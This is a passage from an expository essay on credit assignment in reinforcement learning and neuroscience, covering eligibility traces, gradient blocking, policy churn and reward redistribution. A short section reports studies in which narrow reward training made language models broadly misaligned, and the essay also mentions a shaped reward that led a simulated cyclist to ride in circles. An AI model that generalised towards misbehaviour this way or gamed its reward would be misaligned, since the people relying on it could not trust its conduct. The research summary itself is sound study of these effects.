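With γ = 1 and α = 0.1 again, a trace at λ = 0.95 halves every 13 or 14 minutes, and about 10⁻⁸ of it remains after 360 steps. The first illness therefore lowers the estimate for lunch by about a billionth. To keep half the trace until six, λ has to be about 0.998.

| λ | Trace left from noon | Trace left from 5:30 | Illnesses until the estimate for lunch is half right |
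|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | about 3,600 |
| 0.95 | 0.00000001 | 0.21 | about 185 |
| 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.94 | about 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last column assumes that the eater has the same lunch and passes through the same 360 states every day. In that case, even λ = 0.95 helps a great deal, because each illness shifts the prediction of illness earlier by an average of two minutes instead of a tenth of a minute.

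But in the column for half past five, at λ = 0.998, the toast has a trace of 0.94, nearly twice that of the dish. This is harmless if every state includes a memory of lunch, since anyone who has eaten the dish can expect to be ill at six. It becomes a problem when the learner gives values to individual foods and events, as an animal must to use what it has learned somewhere new. One illness then lowers the value of the dish by 0.05 and the value of the toast by 0.094. A car ride at half past five would lose as much value as the toast, although a rat would be unlikely to blame a car ride for nausea. At λ = 1, every food and event since noon loses 0.1.

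The toast's value would recover, because each healthy day of eating toast removes a tenth of the remaining error, so half of it is gone in about a week. But hundreds of earlier days of harmless toast do nothing to prevent the drop, because the learning rate α is the same whether a food has been eaten once or five hundred times.

An eligibility trace that depends only on time can assign credit to food eaten well before the illness, but it can't identify which food was the cause. It gives more credit to foods eaten more recently, and changing λ only changes how quickly credit falls with time.

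Simple traces also can't explain why an extra drink four hours before the poison weakened the aversion in Kalat and Rozin's rats. In Barto and Sutton's version, a second visit to a state adds to the remaining trace, which would strengthen the aversion. A *replacing* trace instead resets to 1 at each visit, so the extra drink would make no difference.

### A trace that peaks late

The preference for recent events comes from the shape of the trace, and other shapes are possible. Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, replaced the single fading record with a chain of them, modelled on a series of chemical reactions in a cell. An event raises the first record, which feeds the second as it fades, and so on. With n records that each fade at rate a, the strength of the last one after time t is proportional to

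tⁿ⁻¹e⁻ᵃᵗ

It starts at zero, peaks at t = (n − 1)/a, and then declines. More records make the peak narrower.

The researchers tested this by showing a neural network a new image every 200 milliseconds and delaying the error signal for each one. On handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked well with a delay of two seconds, or ten images, but failed at four seconds or more. Longer chains kept accuracy high at delays of up to ten seconds. On colour photographs, ordinary traces did worse at every delay tested. On a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, even the best chain reached at most half the score that a perfect memory allowed.

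With a chain of ten records that peaks at six hours, the eater would not blame the toast, whose trace would be less than a millionth of the dish's. But the eater would still blame the coffee at one o'clock, whose trace would be 87% of the dish's. The learner would also have to know the delay in advance. If the dish took only two hours to cause illness, its trace would be 2% of the peak, and the learner would mainly blame whatever it had eaten six hours before the illness. Rats learn aversions over delays from minutes to many hours, so a narrow peak can't explain their learning. A broad peak might fit the observation by Kwok and Boakes that learning is weaker when illness follows within half an hour.

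### Three factors at a synapse

Klopf and Barto were also thinking about nerve cells, and neuroscientists have since looked for eligibility traces at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Under the classic rule named after Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the cell before it and the cell after it are active together. Outcomes come too late to affect this change. A *three-factor rule* splits the change into two stages. Activity on both sides of the synapse leaves a temporary mark, and the synapse's strength changes only if a third signal arrives while the mark lasts.

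Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as two equations:

de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M(t)

Here x is the activity before the synapse, y is the state of the cell after it, e is the mark, and w is the strength of the connection. The mark fades with a time constant τ, falling to 37% of its strength in that time. M is the third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, and it can reach many cells at once. If M is zero, the connection does not change, and if M is negative, a marked connection weakens. When M stands for reward minus expected reward, the rule has the same form as TD(λ), with e as the trace and M as the error.

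Eugene Izhikevich's 2007 model applied eligibility traces to networks of cells that communicate in brief spikes. The order and timing of spikes on the two sides of a synapse determine its trace, and a later reward signal converts the trace into a lasting change. Frémaux and Gerstner explain in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (2016) that models of this kind strengthen a synapse more if its spikes came just before the reward. Many unrelated synapses also have traces when the reward arrives. Only synapses whose activity goes with reward over many trials strengthen consistently, so the network needs repetition to find the cause.

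Theorists generally assumed that eligibility traces last between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Gerstner and colleagues explain this range with the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle three times, taking about a second each time, and gets it on the third attempt. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it is gone before the reward comes. A much longer trace can make movements harder to learn, because the two failed reaches are strengthened almost as much as the successful one.

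### How long the marks last

When theorists made that assumption, almost no one had measured a trace at a synapse. Yagishita and colleagues did so in 2014 in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine and helps select actions. They released the transmitter glutamate onto single spines, the tiny bumps on a nerve cell that receive inputs, and made the cell fire immediately afterwards. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second and activated dopamine fibres with light, either during that second or at various times before and after it. Spines grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second after it ended. Dopamine two seconds before the pairing or four seconds after it had no effect. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020), a later modelling study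 from some of the same researchers, describes the window as only a few seconds.

Gerstner and colleagues reviewed this experiment together with others in the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation.

| Tissue | Third factor | Delay that worked | Delay that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Slices of cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
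| Slices of cortex, weakening | Serotonin | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Slices of hippocampus | Long electrical pulse in the receiving cell | 2 seconds | |
| Slices of hippocampus | Dopamine | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

Brzosko and colleagues reported the one-minute result in 2015. They stimulated the cells for about eight minutes, then washed dopamine over the tissue for about ten. Only the start of the dopamine was delayed, so the experiment does not show that a short burst would work after a minute. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the result has more to do with how synapses preserve a change than with learning from reward.

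The long electrical pulse (a *plateau potential*) produces fast learning. In living mice, a single pulse can make a hippocampal cell respond to a new place. Bittner and colleagues, who studied the effect in 2017, think that input to a synapse is enough to mark it, whatever the receiving cell is doing. Gerstner and colleagues think the receiving cell must also be partly active, and propose testing this by stimulating one synapse alone. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* supports the Bittner group's view, citing later experiments that do not fit a rule requiring activity on both sides of the synapse at once. If input alone is enough, far more synapses will be marked when an outcome arrives.

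Behavioural data give a similar figure. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) fitted eight learning algorithms to people's choices in a task with delayed reward and estimated that the memory of earlier choices fades over about ten seconds.

Research on how synapses keep their strength has found a much longer-lasting mark. Strong stimulation strengthens a synapse in a brain slice within minutes, but the gain fades unless the cell makes new proteins. Researchers found in the 1990s that the synapse holds a "tag" for about an hour, and that a signal such as dopamine during that hour can make the gain last. This *synaptic tagging* also fits three-factor rules, but the synapse has already strengthened before the third factor arrives, and the tag only determines whether the gain persists. In taste aversion learning, by contrast, the animal seems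 to learn nothing bad about the food until it falls ill.

None of these eligibility traces would last long enough for an animal to link a food to the illness that follows. With a time constant of ten seconds, about one part in 10⁷⁸ of the trace would remain after half an hour. With a time constant of an hour, 61% would remain after half an hour, which would be enough for the mice that fell ill 30 minutes after their Kool-Aid. But only 0.25% would remain after six hours and about six parts in a million after twelve, and some rats learn over such delays.

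Eligibility traces may last longer at synapses involved in taste. Gerstner and colleagues expect that traces could last longer in some brain regions than in others, and see the hour-long tag as a sign that the brain has mechanisms it can adjust to different timescales. But the experiments in the table did not test the synapses that matter for taste aversion, so a trace of many hours there is still a conjecture.

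When flavour cells are reactivated, as described above, the trace need not stay at each synapse. It could spread through the whole cell, as protein kinase A, the enzyme Zimmerman and colleagues proposed, did in Yagishita's experiment. Gerstner and colleagues accept that the brain may also have other ways to connect distant events, such as memories held in the ongoing activity of a network.

### Marking some events more strongly

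Traces can start at different strengths for different events. Suppose the learner adds 1 to the trace for a new food, 0.1 for a familiar food, and nothing for a car ride or a quarrel. With λ = 0.998, the dish has a trace of 0.50 at six o'clock and the toast has a trace of 0.094. The illness now lowers the liking for the dish about five times as much as the liking for toast, and does not change the liking for the car ride.

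These starting strengths are invented, but the protein kinase A recordings suggest the brain does something similar. Attention could also limit which synapses get a mark, and Gerstner and colleagues describe models that add attention as a fourth factor.

Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues tried much longer delays, with the error signal taking two minutes to pass through each layer of a network. Each record would have had to hold hundreds of images, so they let only the 1.25% of images with the largest errors leave a trace. Longer chains then learned better than ordinary traces, even over these delays. The researchers assumed that a separate signal could identify the important images almost immediately, while the detailed correction came later.

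A selective trace has to meet the same condition for the eater, who must decide at noon how strongly to mark the dish, six hours before finding out that it matters. Novelty can guide that decision because the eater can detect it at the first bite. It doesn't help the diner at the buffet, who would mark all twelve new dishes equally strongly.

*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) applies selective traces to the training of language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. It argues that ordinary traces may make the updates noisy because they pass credit back to earlier tokens indiscriminately. It also cites several selective methods from 2020 to 2022.

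### Averaging over many pasts

An ordinary trace records only the path that the learner took this time. If an agent finds a key, opens a door and gets a reward, the trace gives credit to finding that key, but none to the spare key it found last week. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore use the *expected trace*, the average of the traces the learner has had on its visits to a state:

z(s) = E[eₜ | Sₜ = s]

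where eₜ is the ordinary trace at time t. When a surprise occurs in state s, the learner changes its estimates in proportion to this average. It can then learn about every route that tends to lead to s from one reward.

In one test, an agent wandered at random across a small grid from one corner to the opposite one, where it found a reward one time in five. The first reward came in the seventh episode. One-step TD then changed the estimate for one square, TD(λ) changed the estimates for squares on that episode's path, and the expected trace also changed those for squares on the paths of earlier, unrewarded episodes. In another test, up to 128 parallel corridors led to the same place. As the number of corridors increased, the errors of TD(λ) grew quickly and those of the expected trace grew more slowly. The expected trace also sped up learning in the video games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

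"Expected Eligibility Traces" proves that, with exact expected traces, the average update is the same as with ordinary traces and its variance is no higher. The proof requires the state to contain everything relevant about the past. Suppose instead that the state at 5:59 is just "on the sofa", and the eater has sat there on a hundred evenings, once after having the new dish for lunch and 99 times after a sandwich. The expected trace, averaged over those evenings, is then almost entirely sandwich, so the illness would mostly put the eater off sandwiches. Animals do the reverse and blame the unusual food. If the state includes a memory of lunch, the mistake disappears, but the average then covers only afternoons that began with the new dish, and after one such afternoon it is no better than an ordinary trace.

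### Traces return to deep learning

For years, researchers seldom used eligibility traces with large neural networks. Many believed the two did not work well together, and a popular alternative was to store past experience in a buffer and learn from random samples of it. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood challenged this in 2024 with Stream-X, a family of algorithms that learn from each step as it happens and then discard it. The algorithms matched some methods that use a buffer by adjusting the learning rate automatically and starting the network with many of its connections at zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) then combined traces with a more stable form of TD learning.

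Networks usually learn better if each parameter has its own learning rate that changes during training, but changing rates are hard to combine with eligibility traces. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) proved that a changing rate has to go into the trace when the event happens. Multiplying by the current rate when the error arrives gives a different total. Adam, the most common method for setting these rates, bases them on the size of the corrections, which depend on errors that have not yet happened at the time of the event. Elelimy and White's method uses only how strongly each parameter affects the network's current output.

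This method gives a higher rate to parameters that have had little effect recently. If each food had its own parameters, a new dish would leave a stronger trace than toast, provided the running average went back far enough to include earlier meals of toast. This would be a simple form of selective marking, although Elelimy and White designed the method for a different purpose.

They tested it on simulated robots, running each algorithm 30 times for five million steps. One version scored highest on two of the seven tasks, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup. On two others, it learned faster than its rivals but ended with similar scores. PPO, a standard method that uses a small buffer, did better at making a two-legged robot walk. With Adam applied in the usual way, the same algorithm did not learn to control the humanoid robot. Their methods also beat the Stream-X algorithm on each of five simplified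 Atari games. Compared with DQN, which uses a large buffer, they did better on one game, about the same on two and worse on two.

These results show that traces can work in deep networks and can sometimes replace a store of past experience, but they provide little evidence about long delays. In the robot tasks, Elelimy and White set λ to 0.8, which removes 89% of a trace within ten steps.

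## Why does one number not say which part of the learner should change?

Even if an eligibility trace worked perfectly and assigned the −1 at six o'clock only to the choice of lunch, the penalty would still not indicate whether to change the eater's perception, prediction, preference or action.

### Ned and the spider

In the essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a human brain redesigned around a single learning rule. When something very bad happens, the rule works back through time and edits synapses all over the brain to make the event less likely in similar situations. In his example, a man called Ned has this brain. Ned is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

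The rule makes Ned less keen on camping in the outback, as its designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Any of these changes would have spared him the fright. Byrnes calls this problem "wishful thinking".

How long the problem lasts depends on what triggers the penalty. Ned's penalty comes from seeing the spider, so he avoids the penalty if he stops recognising spiders. If it came from being bitten, keeping his eyes shut would lead to more penalties, and after enough bites he should learn to look by the same rule. The eater's case is like the second one, because the dish causes illness whether or not the eater recognises it. But the eater would have to fall ill repeatedly to correct the problem, and the first illness could still damage the eater's perception.

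### A part that predicts and a part that acts

Byrnes cites Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem*, which describes how *actor-critic* methods divide the learner in two. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates value. If the critic's estimate rises after an action, the action was probably good, so the actor should take it more often. The actor learns to get more reward, but the critic learns only to be accurate, because a critic rewarded for high estimates could raise them all.

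Demski thinks learning to act has to depend on something like a critic, because only predictions can be checked directly against what happened. He calls this the "gradient gap". He dislikes dividing the learner into a part that predicts and a part that acts, because this keeps practical concerns out of the predicting part. A learner with limited time should concentrate on predicting things that matter, but if rewards can influence what the predicting part learns, they may also corrupt it.

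His example of corruption comes from the *classifier systems* that John Holland began developing in the 1970s. These programs consisted of many small rules. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasites, which collected credit by activating useful rules but contributed nothing themselves.

### Every weight gets its own correction

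Backpropagation is, as Demski describes it, a theoretically sound way to turn feedback about a whole system into feedback for each part, and it provides a good reply to Byrnes. In the policy gradient rule, the return G is the same for every weight, but the rule multiplies it by a gradient that measures how much that weight affected the probability of the chosen action. A weight that had no effect does not change. The number therefore doesn't need to identify the part at fault, because the learner can compute each part's contribution from its own connections.

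A network with only two weights is enough to test this reply. The dish provides an input x, and a perception weight w turns it into a percept, p = w·x. A preference weight v turns the percept into a tendency to eat, v·p, and the probability of eating is

π(eat) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛᵖ)

If x, w and v all start at 1, this probability is 0.73. The eater has the dish and falls ill, so G is −1. For the preference weight, the gradient is (1 − 0.73) · p, or 0.27. For the perception weight it is (1 − 0.73) · v · x, which is also 0.27. Therefore

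Δv = −0.27α and Δw = −0.27α

The gradient has given each weight its own correction, and both corrections are mathematically right. They are identical because weakening the percept reduces the probability of eating exactly as much as weakening the preference does.

The difference matters only because the eater uses the percept for other things. Suppose the eater can also name the dish when a friend asks about it, with a tendency of 3p, which gives a 95% chance of naming it correctly. With a learning rate of 1, one illness lowers the chance of eating the dish from 73% to 63%. It also lowers the chance of naming the dish correctly from 95% to 90%, although the eater had never named it wrongly.

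Later rewards for correct naming could repair this damage. But an animal that relied on this would need more experience with every behaviour that used the percept, and some of its mistakes in the meantime could be dangerous.

Replacing the actor with a critic does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose v·p is now an estimate of how good the dish is. The estimate was 1 and the outcome was −1, so the error is −2, and both weights fall by 2α. This trains the critic to be accurate, but the error in a single number still doesn't show whether perception or preference was at fault. To protect perception, the learner has to train it on something else, such as predicting what the dish will look or smell like a moment later, and prevent the penalty from changing it.

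### Blocking the gradient at the percept

Programmers can use a *stop-gradient* to keep the penalty from changing w. The percept p still passes forward to the preference weight v, but the program treats p as a fixed number when it calculates the corrections. In the example, v still falls by 0.27α, while w stays at 1.

In this example, the learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and falls ill repeatedly. It learns only from the meals that make it ill, because refusing the dish brings a reward of 0 and changes nothing.

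| Illnesses | Perception weight, no block | Chance of eating, no block | Perception weight, with block | Chance of eating, with block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 56% | 1 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 50% | 1 | 19% |

Without the block, both weights shrink towards zero together. The eater ends up barely able to perceive the dish, and the chance of eating it falls towards 50% but never below it. With the block, the preference weight becomes negative, so the eater recognises the dish and refuses it.

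This failure depends on the two weights starting equal. If the perception weight w starts at 1.1 and the preference weight v at 0.9, and the learning steps are small, w falls to about 0.63 by the time v reaches zero. It then recovers, because an eater that dislikes the dish does better by recognising it. So reward can repair the perception it has damaged, as it might for Ned if he kept getting bitten. But if the starting values are swapped, v stays positive and w becomes negative. The eater still likes what the dish used to look like, but now perceives the dish as the opposite of that.

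Blocking the gradient slows learning slightly at first, because only one weight is changing. A more serious problem is that reward can no longer train perception to pick out the differences that matter. If a poisonous mushroom and a harmless one produce the same percept, the eater can only learn to avoid both, unless perception learns to separate them for some other reason. Demski makes this objection to protecting the part of a learner that predicts.

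The block also doesn't limit the change to one food. If another food produces a percept half as strong, the learner's tendency to eat it falls by 0.13α when its tendency to eat the dish falls by 0.27α. Animals don't seem to shield their sensory areas completely either, since the taste cortex of mice responded differently to salt after the mice learned to avoid it.

Robot designers have tried both approaches. The robotics company Physical Intelligence starts with a model already trained on images and text, then adds a module that produces smooth movements. It found that gradients from the new module interfered badly with the model's ability to process language. Driess et al. (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that simply adding such a module slows training and reduces how much of the model's earlier knowledge the robot can use. They therefore block the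 module's gradients from reaching the original model, and train that model separately on text and a simplified version of the movements. Freezing the original model altogether also fails, because it has never learned the features the module needs to move a robot.

These robots learn by imitating demonstrations, so a scalar reward does not cause their problems. A much more detailed error signal can also damage what a network has already learned if the signal passes through the same weights.

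Even useful changes to perception can disrupt other parts of the learner that rely on it. The robot in *UniIntervene++* (2026) has one program that learns to move and another that decides when to intervene. The second program processes camera images through a frozen copy of the first one's visual system, so that its input doesn't keep shifting as the first program learns.

### How much one update changes elsewhere

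In a large network, an update can change the response to situations unrelated to the experience behind it. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in programs learning to play Atari games. One program, a version of DQN, estimated the value of every action and normally took the one with the highest estimate. After a single update using 32 remembered moments of play, its preferred action had changed in about 9% of the situations checked.

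The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. The median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, the program's preferred action in each situation changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full training run.

To find the cause of these changes, which they call *churn*, Schaul and colleagues trained the network directly on the returns from a fixed set of games. Churn was just as common, so neither TD learning nor shifting data explains it. But it dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a simple linear one. They concluded that churn requires both a network in which each update can affect every situation and a noisy learning process. A network learning to classify handwritten digits showed little churn.

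Much of this churn does no harm, because in many moments of a game several actions are equally good. In the game Pong, the preferred action kept changing in about 5% of situations per update even after the program had stopped improving and was playing about as well as possible. Churn can also help, because it makes the program try different actions. Programs often learned well without deliberate random moves, but in most games their performance collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from their play.

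Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for the spread. If the learner updates its estimate for situation s, its estimate for another situation s′ changes by approximately

ΔQ(s′) ≈ α · δ · ∇Q(s′) · ∇Q(s)

The last two terms list how strongly each weight affects each estimate. Their product, the overlap, is large when the two estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. In the two-weight network, eating and naming share only the perception weight, and their overlap is 1 × 3, so the tendency to name the dish falls by three times 0.27α. Blocking the gradient reduces the overlap to zero.

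Tang and Berseth reduced churn by adding a second batch of experiences to each update and penalising the network for changing its outputs on that batch. This also improved learning in several kinds of task. The eater's equivalent would be checking during the illness that toast still seems as appetising as before. The learner needs examples of what should stay the same, and the penalty for the illness does not provide them.

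Later work found that churn matters more when tasks keep changing. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn grows as a network loses its ability to learn new tasks (*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, 2025). Their version of the remedy beat related methods in most of the 24 changing environments they tested. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* instead adds a fixed pathway to the network beside the one that learns.

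### Reward can preserve what a model knows

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a single reward damaged existing knowledge less than detailed instruction did, the opposite of what churn might suggest. The researchers trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and others from a reward that indicated only success or failure. The researchers then tested all of them on unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

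The models that learned from reward kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task. Models that learned from examples lost much more, especially in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network sees a 4 and gives a 50% chance to "4", 10% to "2" and the rest to odd digits. Rewarding any even answer can eliminate the odd answers while keeping "4" five times as likely as "2". Training on a teacher's examples that always use "2" forces the network to reverse this preference, even though both answers are correct.

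The researchers measured this disturbance with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities a model gives its answers before and after training:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the sum covers every possible answer y to a question x. Averaged over questions from the new task, this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network. So a large change in a weight need not do much harm, as long as the changes together do not alter the network's answers. This limits what the two-weight example can show about large networks, which have many more ways to compensate.

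Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers, which are already close to what it would normally produce, not because the reward is a single number. Shenfeld and colleagues also had a model generate its own answers, discarded the wrong ones and trained it to reproduce the rest. It forgot about as little as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers worked out the ideal examples for the small network (the correct ones closest to its existing answers), supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than training with reward did.

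*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a similar effect mathematically in a very simple model. Training only on correct examples can still cause forgetting if the examples also teach a particular style, because fitting the style can move the boundary between right and wrong answers. Under ideal conditions, rewarding correctness does not change the balance between styles.

These results are good evidence that a learner can improve from a scalar reward without losing its other skills. But for the method to work, the learner must already produce the right behaviour sometimes, and it needs repeated attempts to make that behaviour more common. An animal that changes its diet after one illness has to make a large change from a single example. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test the largest models, nor did they test methods that learn from stored experience, such as DQN, where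 Schaul and colleagues found so much churn.

### Narrow rewards with wide effects

A model can keep its skills while its behavior changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments that rewarded language models for incorrect answers in a narrow subject. As training went on, the models gave more incorrect answers and increasingly behaved badly in other situations. Researchers had already found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, when they trained models on examples of bad answers. The new experiments showed that a scalar reward could produce it too.

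This is surprising if one thinks of the reward as a source of information, since a score for each answer doesn't describe how to behave elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that broad misbehaviour may be "easy to specify" because the model already has an internal representation of it, which the reward then only has to strengthen. Similarly, the penalty in the two-weight network affected naming because naming already depended on the percept.

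In the reinforcement learning experiments, models that started without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models that had it. This result fits the idea that reward mainly strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, although it does not show which parts of the network changed.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes related work that provides more direct evidence of a shared internal cause. Training models on bad advice suppressed internal features linked to giving explanations and helpful advice, and the models behaved better again when researchers reactivated those features. If a few features influence conduct across many subjects, a reward that changes them in one subject will also change conduct in the others.

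*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* also reports that the effects of training spread, in this case usefully. Models trained by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits behaved better in other subjects too, and held up better when users tried to provoke bad behaviour. This would not have happened if training had affected only the situations it covered. An animal likewise needs its learning to spread somewhat, because the next serving of a food will never look or taste exactly like the one that made it ill.

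## Which algorithms carry credit across a long delay?

Eligibility traces divide credit according to how long ago each event happened. Since 2018, researchers have built many algorithms that divide it in other ways but still receive a single number per step. That number doesn't indicate what caused it, so each algorithm adds something: a model of what leads to what, a prior guess about what is good, a store of memories, or a coarser division of time.

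### Moving the penalty to lunchtime

Suppose the −1 came with the first bite of the dish at noon, and nothing at all happened at six. The day's total would be the same, and the delay would be gone. RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewrites the rewards in this way. It trains a neural network to predict the return of the whole episode at every step, and the new reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

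new reward at step t = g(t) − g(t − 1)

where g is the prediction. If the eater rarely orders the dish, a well-trained network predicts about 0 before lunch, −1 once the eater has ordered it, and −1 for the rest of the afternoon. The prediction changes only at noon, so noon gets the whole penalty. If the network is less well trained and predicts only −0.8, noon gets −0.8 and the remaining −0.2 arrives at the end. The new rewards always add up to the old total, so the best way to behave stays the same even when the network is wrong.

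The network must register the dish in its prediction at noon, rather than late in the day. Every afternoon state includes a memory of lunch, so a network could ignore the dish at noon and read it from the state at 5:59, which would leave the penalty where it was. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between consecutive steps. The memory of lunch changes only at noon, so the dish appears only in noon's input. They also use an LSTM, a type of network with memory cells that hold information over many steps. Its prediction tends to stay the same unless it stores something new, so uneventful minutes get rewards close to zero.

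One of their tests resembles the eater's day. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its score. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. With any other opening, it gains 50 immediately. The researchers counted how many episodes each method needed to learn the better opening, then repeated the test with a longer delay.

| Method | Episodes needed, delay of 20 | Episodes needed, delay of 25 |
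|---|---|---|
| SARSA(λ), which uses eligibility traces | 273,000 | 454,000 |
| Look-back advice, a form of reward shaping | 57,000 | 112,000 |
| RUDDER | 1,050 | 1,240 |

The extra five steps made little difference to the number of episodes RUDDER needed, but increased the number for eligibility traces (with λ set to 0.9) by about two thirds. RUDDER still needed about a thousand episodes. Its network learns by comparing completed episodes, so it can't separate the effect of the dish from that of the coffee until it has records of days with only one of them.

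The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games. Adding RUDDER to the standard method PPO gave higher final scores on 29 games and lower scores on 23. It helped most on four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where it moved reward to the moments when the player steered the ball. The researchers limited the network to stretches of 500 frames. They warn that RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences, can introduce false rewards, and may waste time when rewards aren't delayed.

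*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One fits a reward to every step so that the rewards for an episode add up to its return. Another gives every step an equal share of the return, a division that Minsky thought could solve only weak problems. Randomized Return Decomposition compromises between them by fitting the rewards using random samples of the steps, which takes less computation than using every step.

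### Liking as an early estimate

*Potential-based shaping* also provides an earlier signal, but it leaves the original reward in place and adds a second one:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and Φ, the *potential*, is a guess about how good each state is. Moving to a state that looks better adds a bonus, and moving back subtracts the same amount (if γ is 1). Over an episode that ends at a potential of zero, these changes to the reward always sum to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does in between, so they can't change which behaviour is best. Bonuses designed less carefully can change it. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) warns that excessive shaping can divert an agent from its original task. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in small circles.

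For the eater, with γ = 1, let Φ be −1 from the first bite of the dish until six o'clock and 0 otherwise. The first bite then adds −1 − 0 = −1 to the reward. Nothing is added during the afternoon, and at six the addition is 0 − (−1) = +1, which cancels the penalty for the illness. The right potential therefore removes the delay completely, but someone has to supply it.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposed that taste supplies the potential for animals. An animal needs nourishment from food, but digestion is too slow for the animal to learn from it which actions were worthwhile. The pleasure of a sweet taste arrives at once and usually predicts nourishment, so it can act as the potential. This gives a reason for the distinction that Kent Berridge and others draw between "liking", the pleasure of a taste, and "wanting", a food's power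 to make the animal seek it out. On Dayan's account, wanting ultimately depends on signals from the gut, and liking is an early estimate of those signals.

He tested the idea in small simulations. In one, an animal had a 30% chance of finding a morsel, and digestion brought a reward of 1 about ten steps later. Ordinary TD learning was slow to learn that the starting place was worth 0.3. Adding a potential of 1 from the bite until digestion made learning much faster, because the values of the states in between no longer had to be learned.

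Another simulation compared three foods. The value of a food that was sweet but not nourishing rose quickly and then fell to zero. The value of a nourishing food that was not sweet rose slowly but ended up highest. A food whose sweetness matched its nourishment reached the right value early. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so these results are predictions.

Taste aversion corresponds to a change in the potential, Φ. Suppose the dish tasted good before the illness, with Φ = 0.5, and the illness lowers Φ to −1. The eater's next bite produces a signal of −1 − 0 = −1 within a second of the fork being lifted, and the eater can reject the food immediately. Ordinary one-step learning can then lower the value of lifting the fork and, after further encounters, of ordering the dish, without another illness.

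This is consistent with Dickinson's walk to the melon stall and with the rats that kept pressing a lever until they had tasted the food again. Dayan connects his account to incentive learning, which is how Balleine and Dickinson explain such cases.

The animal still has to link the illness once to a dish it ate six hours earlier, in order to change the right potential. Dayan doesn't give a rule for this, and calls for research into how liking changes. But the problem is now much smaller, because the animal only has to pick out a flavour and change how much it likes it. It doesn't have to revise the many decisions that led to the meal until the next bite.

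The simulated signal is right only if the potential stays high throughout digestion. When Dayan made it fade steadily instead, the estimated value rose, dipped for a while and then recovered. He thinks it would be hard for a brain to hold the potential that long, and harder still to remember which food caused a later signal from the gut. In experiments, animals fed nourishing and non-nourishing pellets less than two minutes apart often confused the two.

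Good and bad experiences may also work differently. Dayan reports that learning about a food's nourishment changes liking little compared with wanting, although researchers once expected it to act entirely through liking. When an eater wrongly dislikes a safe dish, the shaping formula returns the +1 at six o'clock only if they have eaten it, so an eater who always refuses the dish never learns that it is safe.

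### Recalling the key at the door

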